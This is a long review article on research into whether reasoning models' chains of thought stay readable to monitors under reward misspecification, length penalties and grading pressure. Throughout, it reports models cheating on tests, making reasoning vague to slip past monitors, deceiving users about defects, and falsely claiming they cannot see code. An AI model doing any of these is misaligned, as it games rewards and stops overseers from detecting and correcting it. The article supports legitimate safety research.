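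Most of the gain came early, as in OpenAI's runs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this, because the first column records the highest point in the first 300 steps, so even a score that only fluctuated would appear to show a gain. Still, results differed considerably between kinds of data. When the larger model trained only on science, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and substantially on code.

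Instruction-following data helped even when models saw it only after training on the other three kinds of data. With a final stage of instruction following alone, the larger model's best average score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for a version that never saw instruction-following data. For the smaller model, the scores were 0.566 and 0.420. The extra stage also lengthened training from 800 steps to 1,200, but training longer on other data generally produced only small gains.

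Better task performance didn't explain the improvement in monitorability. Most models kept getting better at their tasks after monitorability had stalled, and the link between the two varied across models and subjects. Skill at following instructions didn't predict monitorability well either.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. Xiong and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the smaller model solved them in 16 attempts. The model's average g-mean² was 0.39 after training on easy problems (those it solved at least half the time), 0.36 after training on a mixture, and 0.21 after training on hard problems. The learning rule partly explains this. On hard problems, all the attempts in a group often fail, so every advantage is zero and the model has little to learn from.

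Xiong and colleagues think the gains come largely from the model settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. Training runs with less varied responses usually had higher monitorability. On hard problems, the model seldom succeeded often enough for such patterns to form. They also found slightly lower monitorability when training allowed longer responses, averaging 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. They suggest the longer responses were more diffuse.

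Harder test questions also produced lower scores. This seems to contradict the argument that difficult problems force a model to show its reasoning. But in a hint test, a model that cannot solve a problem can copy the answer from the hint. Difficulty then makes copying more attractive without making written reasoning necessary.

Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. As monitorability rose, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, but the answer tended to draw less on the reasoning. A hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may become better at mentioning hints without relying more on its reasoning. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

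They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and seeing whether the model's answer changed with it. For the larger model, versions that scored well on hint tests also tended to follow the altered reasoning. For the smaller model, this link was less consistent outside mathematics. So, at least in the larger model, the gain is probably more than a habit of repeating the prompt, but the hint test alone would not have shown this.

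Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported an earlier, less encouraging result. Xiong and colleagues cite it and OpenAI's study for the pattern that monitorability improves early in training, then stalls or declines. Disclosure can remain low even after an early gain, as in the hint-test results that Barez and colleagues collected.

### When the reward contradicts the task

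In all these experiments, the reward mostly agreed with what the prompt asked for. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what happens when the two disagree. They trained two OpenAI models and one Nvidia model on tasks in which the reward favoured the wrong behaviour, and trained copies of the same models with the right reward for comparison. Neither reward depended on the reasoning text.

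| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the wrong reward favoured | How often models did this after training | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | A response over the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | A fair comparison of two responses | A strong preference for the one by Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

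Models trained with the right reward never went over the word limit or favoured Gemini, and 11% to 15% of their programs passed only some of the tests. The wrong reward caused most of the violations. The monitor, which read the prompt and the reasoning, flagged only 18% of the violations on average.

In the writing task, the models sometimes wrote three times the limit, even though their reasoning was mainly about staying within it. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. The researchers had chosen pairs of responses that people liked equally, but a monitor looking at one comparison would see only that the judge strongly preferred one response.

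The learning rule may explain how a model could keep writing about a limit it no longer follows. Yan and Hewitt used groups of eight responses and subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight chains of thought include "I need to stay under 909 words", but one response runs over. That response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.125. The sentence gets a weight of +0.875 in the long response and −0.125 in each of the other seven, so its weights add up to zero.

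Training puts no pressure on the model to remove the sentence, because it is equally common in rewarded and unrewarded responses. But training does make the long answer more likely. Over many updates, the model's behaviour could move away from its stated intention while the statement stays the same. This could happen even if the model has no skill at disguising its reasoning and is under no pressure to do so.

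The coding results varied greatly between training runs. In some runs, the models wrote a draft of the program in their reasoning, and the monitor could spot the faults. In others, the reasoning of OpenAI's two models shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which contained nothing the monitor could use to find faults. A program that only has to pass some tests may require less thought than one that has to pass them all.

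When Yan and Hewitt replaced a weaker monitor with a stronger one, the average g-mean² rose only from 0.04 to 0.13. The gains came from the writing and coding tasks, where the reasoning sometimes contained clues such as a long list of topics or a draft program. In the judging task, the reasoning contained few clues, and the stronger monitor detected no more violations than the weaker one.

The failure does not require a direct conflict between prompt and reward. Because stating a word limit in the prompt may lead the model to discuss it, Yan and Hewitt repeated the writing task without stating the limit, while still rewarding responses that exceeded it. Monitorability fell further for two of the models but rose for the third, which tended to list the many topics it was about to cover.

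The wrong coding reward made this a severe test because it gave fully correct programs no credit. In ordinary training, a flawed reward is more likely to accept correct answers along with some bad ones, so honest work would still be rewarded. The models were also smaller than the leading ones, and each was trained on a single narrow task. The experiment shows that an outcome reward can produce misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't reveal, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in commercial training.

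### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is how well the reward matched the stated task. If a model earns reward by solving the problem in the prompt, its useful reasoning is usually about that problem, and a monitor can follow it. If the reward favours something else, training can change what the model does while its reasoning stays about the prompt. Developers cannot fully avoid such mismatches, because they cannot check every aspect of a complex task. OpenAI's researchers mention a few cases from their own large training runs in which the final response contained text that seemed designed to fool the model grading it.

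The evidence that a matching reward keeps reasoning informative comes from OpenAI's runs and from Xiong and colleagues, who tested whether models revealed influences unrelated to the training reward. Yan and Hewitt's comparison models don't prove this claim, because they rarely misbehaved and so left little for a monitor to find.

Difficulty also matters, mainly that of the behaviour the monitor is trying to detect. Writing too many words or preferring one label takes no planning, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. The false claims in OpenAI's broken-tools test were similarly easy to make. Solving the muon problem or carrying out a complicated act of sabotage takes more steps, and more of them are likely to appear in the text. This is only a tendency, because a factor can influence many steps of necessary reasoning without the model ever citing it, as Bürger and colleagues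 found with the patient's sex.

The studies also measured different things. In a hint test, the influence is written in the prompt, and a monitor can often detect it from a mention in the reasoning. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, training had stored the influence in the model's parameters. Both sets of models received identical prompts, so there was no cue to mention. A model's reasoning might mention a professor's suggested answer and still omit a preference for Gemini that the model acquired through thousands of rewarded responses. Greenspoon's participants may have been in a similar position if they really didn't notice that an "mmm-hmm" was changing their choice of words.

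OpenAI's tests therefore show that models could still reveal many influences and plans after large-scale training. The tests were not designed to find out whether the reasoning revealed what that particular training had taught the models to do. A developer could get good results on such tests even if the reasoning left this out.

Yan and Hewitt also tested how much the reasoning contributed to the misbehaviour. They took chains of thought from the models trained with the wrong reward and gave them to the original models, which had not had that training. In the writing task, the original models exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time. The reasoning evidently helped produce the long responses, probably because it listed so many topics to cover, yet the monitor usually found nothing wrong with it. A chain of thought can therefore strongly affect the answer and still mislead a reader about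 what the answer will be.

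## What do length penalties take out of the reasoning?

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that under an outcome reward, a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Training therefore doesn't encourage brevity, even though the developer pays for every token. Arora and Zanette (2025) give an extreme case in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They asked a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters what 1 + 1 is, and it wrote more than a page about apples, fingers, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic before answering 2. After training with a length penalty, it reasoned for three sentences.

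Shorter reasoning makes a model cheaper and faster to run, but asking for it did not work in one test. Arora and Zanette told a model to solve maths problems in fewer than 256 tokens, and it wrote about 3,400 on average, compared with 3,800 when the limit was 4,096. Moderate shortening need not reduce accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, accuracy on mathematics and code was highest at an intermediate length.

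### How the penalty works

Arora and Zanette give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of

1 − *α* × *σ*(*z*), where *z* = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct responses to the same question. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

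Suppose a model solves 36 × 24 twice. One response takes 50 tokens and stops at 864. The other continues with "Let me check by splitting 36 instead" and takes 90. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation 20, so *z* is −1 for the short response and +1 for the long one, and *σ*(*z*) is 0.27 and 0.73. With *α* = 0.4, the rewards are:

- short response: 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.89
- long response: 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.71

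Without the penalty, both responses would earn 1, and training would change nothing. With it, the short response earns 0.18 more than the long one. The update then makes every token of the long response less likely, including the tokens of a good check.

If a third attempt had got the sum wrong, both correct responses would have scored higher than it, because being right counts for more than being brief. When the model always gets a question right, training can select only for length. This may help explain why responses to easy problems shrank the most. With *α* = 0.2, the seven-billion-parameter model's responses became 83% shorter on school word problems and 27% shorter on competition problems. Accuracy fell from 92% to 87% on the school problems and from 56% to 52% on the competition ones.

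The strength of the pressure also depends on the learning rule. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel *α* out. If every response is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − *α* and 1, the shortest response's reward is *α*/2 above the average and the standard deviation is *α*/√12, so its advantage is √3 (about 1.73) however small *α* is. When Arora and Zanette included the division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left it out.

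### Charging wrong answers too

Other penalties apply to every response, including wrong ones. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a term equal to −0.5 × length / maximum length. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, a wrong answer loses 0.05 if it is 100 tokens long and 0.40 if it is 800. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, training therefore favours the attempts that stopped early.

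Yuan, Xie and colleagues warn in *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) that penalising length naively can destabilise training and discourage a model from exploring. They penalise only correct responses that are much longer than the shortest correct one, and only once accuracy is steadily improving. On logic problems, this cut the average response length during training by 40% while performance rose by 14 points.

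*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three more designs, shown in the last three rows below.

| Penalty | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's formula | Loses more the longer it is, compared with other correct responses | Length makes no difference |
| Charge for every token | Loses reward with every token | Loses reward with every token |
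| Fixed limit | Loses everything if it runs past the limit before answering | Length makes no difference |
| Target stated in the prompt | Loses reward for missing the target in either direction | The same |
| Comparison within the group | Gains if it is relatively short, loses if it is relatively long | Loses if it is relatively long, never gains |

A fixed length limit puts no pressure on responses that are already short enough, but it can still greatly reduce the total text. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used such a limit and cut output length by over 70%, with better accuracy than earlier methods.

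### Do models still disclose what swayed them?

*Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. It also found that models are generally easier to monitor when set to reason longer. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability and better monitorability at a higher running cost. But changing how long a model reasons when it is used is different from training it to be brief.

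Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that training with a length penalty would make reasoning less monitorable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty on reasoning that exceeded a fixed length.

A developer who checks only accuracy and cost could miss such a loss. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, 2026) criticize research on compressed reasoning in general for the same narrow focus. They found that compression often made models less safe, more likely to make things up, or less reliable across languages, and that the damage varied by method.

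An experiment from early 2026 gave the opposite result on disclosure. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Nvidia model on maths problems, using a length penalty like Arora and Zanette's. They then asked the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The more a model's reasoning had shrunk, the more often it gave the hint as a reason.

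The penalty made short responses more common, which would raise disclosure if the original Qwen3-4B was already more candid in them. The researchers calculated how much disclosure would have risen from this change in lengths alone. With the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The trained models were also more likely to admit using the hint when asked afterwards.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found something in between. They trained two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B on competition maths, then ran two tests. In one, the model helped a user whose opinions it could see or infer, and a monitor had to detect whether those opinions had swayed the answer. No trained model's g-mean² was more than 0.08 below that of the original model, even when training had shortened the reasoning by up to 70%. The shortest texts still began by summarising the user's profile and relating the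 answer to it.

The other test used 150 medical questions, each with an added sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With a target of 512 tokens, however, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

### What could reconcile the results?

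The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because the early-2026 researchers and Lewis-Lim and colleagues both trained versions of Qwen3-4B. The amount of compression may matter. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study, losses on the medical questions correlated with how much the reasoning had shrunk relative to the original model's (0.68), while absolute length predicted them poorly. But the early-2026 experiment cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length without any fall in disclosure.

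The token budget in the prompt may matter more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran their target-trained models with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. On Qwen3-4B, monitorability fell slightly with the largest budget and a lot with the smallest. These runs differed only in the number in the prompt, so lasting changes to the model's parameters cannot account for all of the loss. Part of it seems to come from having to fit an answer into 512 tokens. The models in the early-2026 experiment had no such budget when they answered.

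Studies also measure disclosure differently. An earlier test found less disclosure in length-penalised DeepSeek models, but it only searched their reasoning for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor". A model may mention the professor, write that it will work out the answer independently, and then pick the professor's answer anyway. When the early-2026 researchers retested the same models and counted only reasoning that openly relied on the hint, disclosure rose with the penalty. Long, wavering reasoning has more chances to mention a hint in passing, so a penalty could reduce mentions while increasing open reliance. A monitor that can use any clue in the text might then do worse even as the stricter measure improved.

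Whether disclosing a suggestion shortens the reasoning may also depend on the task. If a model cannot work out an answer, "the professor says C" is about the shortest justification available. On a medical question, the model can instead give a brief clinical argument for the suggested option without mentioning the suggestion. This is a guess, but it would explain why brevity could increase disclosure in one setting and reduce it in another.

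The way a penalty counts length can also matter. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to get around it by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, which presumably lowered the count.

### Can a reader still predict the model?

A monitor looks for one particular influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helps a reader predict what the model will do next. A second language model saw a question and the first model's answer, and then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without its reasoning. If *a*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the reasoning and *a*₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

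(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

The original Olmo3-7B's reasoning raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, a gain of 13.7 out of a possible 35.8 points, for a score of 38%. After training with a length target, its reasoning was about 70% shorter and its score was about 21%. Scores fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but one Qwen3-8B model scored slightly higher after its reasoning shrank by 65%.

Words missing from the reasoning explain only part of the drop in score. In most settings where the score fell, over half of the drop came from the models answering the same question differently across attempts, which no account of their reasoning could have made predictable. When asked to predict diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. With a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients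 in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, although its answers now followed glucose less closely.

### Which words go first?

Length penalties probably remove repetition first, because it doesn't make answers more accurate. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares pairs of responses in which a model followed the same plan for the same question but wrote at least 1.5 times as much in one as in the other. On competition-style maths, the longer responses from most reasoning models were no more accurate. The exception was a group of DeepSeek models, whose longer responses were about two percentage points more accurate. Checking sometimes distinguished the pairs in which the longer response did better from those in which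 it did worse, but restating and elaborating never did.

A penalty should therefore remove restatement before useful checks, but it removes checks as well. In the early-2026 experiment, the word "wait", which usually marks a second thought, became rarer per token as training went on. The longest correct response to a question tended to contain "wait" at a higher rate than the shortest, so the update made the word less likely.

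Some of those second thoughts had been useful. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a long text with one spelling mistake and asked it to count the errors. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%, and in half of its failures it had skimmed paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. The penalty had changed the model's method as well as the amount of text describing it.

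Length penalties seem to remove repetition before they remove mentions of what swayed the answer, judging by the opinion test and the small losses on most of the medical tests. These mentions can be lost in two ways. With a 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the medical cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

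The recast cue is worse for a reader than a missing one. Duncker held that a think-aloud protocol is relatively reliable for what it positively contains. A reader who relied on this would not be misled by an omission, but would take the colleagues' opinion for confirmation when it was probably the cause.

### Human gaps and trained gaps

People thinking aloud leave things out because speech is slower than thought, because practised steps never reach their attention, or because a hard task leaves them no capacity to talk. None of these reasons depends on whether the missing words would have helped them get the answer. The omissions still follow a pattern, because people nearly always leave out automatic steps. That pattern depends on attention, so an expert will skip an automatic step whether mentioning it would make them look good or bad.

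A length penalty favours keeping text only if it improves the chance of a correct answer enough to offset its length. With a penalty of 0.5 × length / maximum length, a maximum of 1,000 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, each token lowers the reward by 0.0005. A 40-token check lowers it by 0.02, so the check is worth including only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. A 12-token sentence admitting that the answer came from a hint lowers the reward by 0.006. If the hint has already settled the answer, the sentence doesn't raise the chance of success, and even a tiny penalty favours leaving it out. The penalty therefore removes text that informs a reader without helping the model, which includes much of what a monitor needs.

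A length penalty favors leaving out a sentence that admits to using a hint, unless writing that sentence is how the model comes to use the hint. In that case, the sentence is part of the working and is worth its length. A penalty can therefore lead a model to omit these admissions systematically, but it doesn't have to.

The evidence for systematic omission is partial. In one coding task in the early-2026 experiment, a heavily penalised model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. It moved the function correctly but often left out the later functions, which needed no editing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need editing, performance fully recovered. The model was omitting code it could treat as unnecessary, and a language model used to check the reasoning detected no sign of this decision.

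The results are less consistent for hints and other cues. A penalty can only act on sentences that the model writes during training, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues and the early-2026 researchers all trained on ordinary maths problems, which contained no hints to admit to. Their tests therefore measure how a general habit of brevity carries over to questions with cues. The pressure would be more direct if the training questions contained hints, because every needless admission would reduce the reward.

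Omissions are also easier to notice when a person thinks aloud than in a shortened chain of thought, which reads as a complete argument. When a participant falls silent, the experimenter notices and can say "Keep on talking". Lewis-Lim and colleagues could measure how much reasoning training had removed because they had the original models for comparison, but someone who has only the finished model cannot tell this from its reasoning.

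## What changes when the reasoning may be read and penalised?

A length penalty removes an admission only because it takes up space, but a grader that reads the reasoning can penalise the admission itself. Telling the truth can then get less reward, as it could when Ribeiro gave tokens for saying "yes". A model's reasoning can also come under pressure when nobody intends to grade it, and it may change merely because the model has learned that somebody reads it.

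| Route | What the grader sees in training | How the reasoning could change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty | The reasoning, on purpose | Text that the grader flags becomes less likely |
| Accidental exposure | The reasoning, by mistake | The same, though usually under weaker pressure |
| Spillover | Only the final output | Pressure on the output carries over to the reasoning |
| Documents about monitoring | No grader is needed | The model learns that somebody reads its reasoning |

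### Penalising the reasoning directly

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described an attempt to train bad intentions out of a model's reasoning. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, one of the company's leading reasoning models sometimes cheated, and its chain of thought included the plan to do so. In one case, the chain of thought included the remarks that a genuine solution would be hard and that the model could make a function called "verify" always return "true". GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, read the reasoning and caught such cases. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat.

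At first the penalty seemed to work, and the model cheated less. With more training, its stated intentions to cheat largely disappeared from the reasoning, but the cheating continued. In one example, most of the reasoning looked like an honest search for a bug, with only a few ambiguous words near the end about changing the test.

A penalty might help early in training and fail later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a very hard task succeeds one time in ten and so earns 0.1 on average. Cheating earns 1, but the penalty reduces this to 0 if the model admits to cheating in its reasoning. A model that always admits to cheating does better by trying honestly. But once it happens to cheat without saying so, that attempt earns the full 1, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

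Special-casing a test is easy, so the model may not have needed to reason about it in writing. If so, it could have dropped the sentence about it without learning a code. Korbak and colleagues expected that training would easily remove this tendency to write things down. Baker's result is weaker evidence about plans that a model has to work out in writing.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect outside OpenAI's systems, on open models in two test environments. One of these used basic programming problems that the model could have solved honestly. Another team trained Qwen3-4B against a monitor and then gave it tasks that had not appeared in that training. The model went on cheating, and the monitor still flagged almost none of its reasoning. The same happened on medical questions that tested whether the model would tell users what they wanted to hear. A developer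 therefore can't assume that a penalty applied in one part of training will affect the model's reasoning only on the tasks used there.

Baker and colleagues recommended against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of leading models, and OpenAI adopted a policy of not grading it directly.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

OpenAI later discovered, using a new automated detection system, that it had broken this policy. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), the company disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller "mini" models, and its Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI saw no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

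Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence about the effects of this grading. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, had seen a draft of OpenAI's report and asked for changes before OpenAI published it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of the trajectories, the complete records of the model's attempts. OpenAI thought this did little harm, mainly because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's rewards and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unchanged, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

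Redwood mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried about rare statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gave a lower reward only in those cases, the penalty would affect 0.1% of 1.5% of all trajectories, or 15 in every million. Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect a change that small, yet the model might learn never to mention such a wish again.

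Whether penalising 15 samples in a million can teach a model anything depends on the total number of samples, and OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Redwood thinks that even this small fraction might exceed all the reinforcement learning in most published experiments on how fast monitorability declines. OpenAI reported experiments in which various amounts of pressure failed to change certain properties of the reasoning, and all but one of them penalised more samples than were penalised in training any of the released models. But the properties it studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, may respond at a different speed from rare admissions. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

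Anthropic exposed the reasoning in more of its training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave the reward function access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported this in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. Graders also had access to the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

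Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function could have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random episodes do is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error touched fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also proposes an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a trajectory and tests whether the reward changes.

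OpenAI's measurements make a large effect on its own models unlikely. We can't assume the same of Anthropic's models, because their exposed share was about five times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking and the graders were different.

### Pressure that spills over from the output

Redwood suspects that these accidents mattered less than ordinary training on the output. It guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output and sometimes think in the output, where training acts on it.

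*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Drori et al., 2025) showed that penalising a model's output can also change its reasoning. Drori and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles and penalised only what it wrote after its chain of thought. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its final explanation. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning too.

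A second experiment came closer to a safety problem. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros, then submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer so that an honest solution would always fail. To succeed, the model had to read the answer from the program's code or change the code. In some runs, another language model read the visible explanation, but not the commands or the reasoning, and penalised any mention of reading the code.

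Early in training, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was reading the code. Later, it wrote as though it were just trying the puzzle again. In its visible explanation, it sometimes claimed that it couldn't see the code in the same turn that it was reading it.

The researchers propose two mechanisms. One, which they call parametric spillover, arises because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output. An update that makes a model less likely to mention something in its output can therefore make the model less likely to mention it in its reasoning too.

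The other, conditional spillover, arises because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation mentions reading the code in 80% of attempts when the reasoning mentions it, and in 20% when the reasoning doesn't. If success earns a reward of 1 and mentioning the code-reading in the explanation subtracts 0.5, successful attempts average 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 when the reasoning mentions it and 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 when it doesn't. Training will therefore favour reasoning that leaves it out, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

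The update rule shows where this enters. Write *r*_task for the reward for solving the task and *r*_pen for the penalty, which is zero or negative. Let *g*_CoT and *g*_out be the directions of parameter change that make the reasoning and the output more likely. The update is then

(*r*_task + *r*_pen) × (*g*_CoT + *g*_out)

Multiplying this out gives a term *r*_pen × *g*_CoT, in which the penalty on the output acts on the reasoning. Drori and colleagues suggest deleting that term:

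*r*_task × *g*_CoT + (*r*_task + *r*_pen) × *g*_out

In the invented example, candid and silent reasoning would then both earn 1, so training would favour neither. Deleting the term does not address shared parameters. For that, the researchers propose using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. A simple version they tried sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs, as one might expect if conditional spillover was still occurring.

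The runs that penalised single words or phrases are not very persuasive. When the researchers penalised "ground truth", the model typically wrote "answer" instead, which hides little from a reader. The runs that used a language model as judge are better evidence, because the subject disappeared from the reasoning along with the word.

A commenter on the research note pointed out that the set-up strongly favoured this outcome, because the cheat was easy, there was only one task, and the model could earn the task reward only by cheating. The penalised models also succeeded less often, at 82.6% against 93.8% without the penalty, so such pressure might reduce performance. The researchers replied that a run four times as long had reached 87%, and that its reasoning mentioned the code even less. Another commenter expected weaker spillover in larger models that distinguish more clearly between reasoning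 and answer. The size of the effect in commercial training is therefore unknown, but developers can hardly avoid the conditions for it, since they all train their models to produce acceptable output.

### Learning that a monitor exists

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels changed a model's reasoning without rewarding or penalising anything. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict invented documents so that it absorbs their claims. They first used these documents to train models to hide known product defects from users. They then trained one version of each model on more documents of the same kind, and another on an equal number of documents about a monitor that inspects the chain of thought, flags signs of deception and has offending models shut down. The documents contained no examples of reasoning.

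All eight models deceived users without detection more often after reading about the monitor. The results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, are below.

| Share of all responses | More documents about hiding defects | Documents about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, and the monitor noticed | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceptive, and the monitor missed it | 1.7% | 25.7% |

The model that had information about the monitor gave deceptive responses less often than the other version, 37.7% of the time against 46.4%. But the monitor missed about 68% of those deceptive responses, compared with about 4% of the other version's.

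A model might get this result by deceiving users without reasoning first. The researchers tested this by making both versions answer without reasoning. The version that had read about the monitor then deceived users in 16.6% of responses, compared with the 25.7% in which it deceived them undetected when it could reason. Its reasoning was therefore helping it deceive users in ways the monitor did not detect. Its reasoning text was also vaguer than the other version's. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought could have come from a case with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the texts from the version that had not read about the monitor, but for only 38.4% from the version that had.

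The effect was smaller when the model needed its reasoning more. In a task where the model had to write a command to leak a password or similar credential, detection fell by 7.4% on turns when it was carrying out the leak and by 22.5% on other turns. This fits Emmons and colleagues' finding that necessary reasoning is harder to hide.

Knowledge of the monitor and a direct penalty can reinforce each other. Haskins and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b on programming problems that it could cheat on by rewriting the tests, while a monitor penalised reasoning about doing so. Models that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected roughly 40% faster than those that had not, though both started at similar rates.

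It is less clear what the models had learned. They may have worked out from the documents that certain thoughts were risky, or the training may have made them avoid topics that the documents associated with detection. A commenter suggested a third explanation, that the models had instructions not to reveal internal information to outsiders and may have applied them to a channel they now believed outsiders could read. Researchers would need evidence from inside the network to decide between these explanations. Haskins and colleagues also stress that such documents were far more concentrated in their training data than they would be in ordinary pretraining, and that their monitor was simpler than the best ones in use. They present the result as a demonstration that this can happen and do not use it to estimate what has already happened.

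### Can models control what their reasoning looks like?

In that experiment, knowing about the monitor reduced detection more for models that were better at following instructions about their reasoning (CoT controllability). The correlation was strong (0.80) but based on only eight models.

In March 2026, models' ability to control their reasoning text looked reassuringly weak. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. The share of chains of thought that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't follow it.

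Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. In one open model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. The Decoder reported that telling models they were being monitored raised their scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI said it did not understand why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and proposed treating the test as an early warning.

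OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's new model with two predecessors using chains of thought of similar length, because longer chains are harder to control.

| Model | Instructions followed, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures come only from the question-answering part of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the March scores. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

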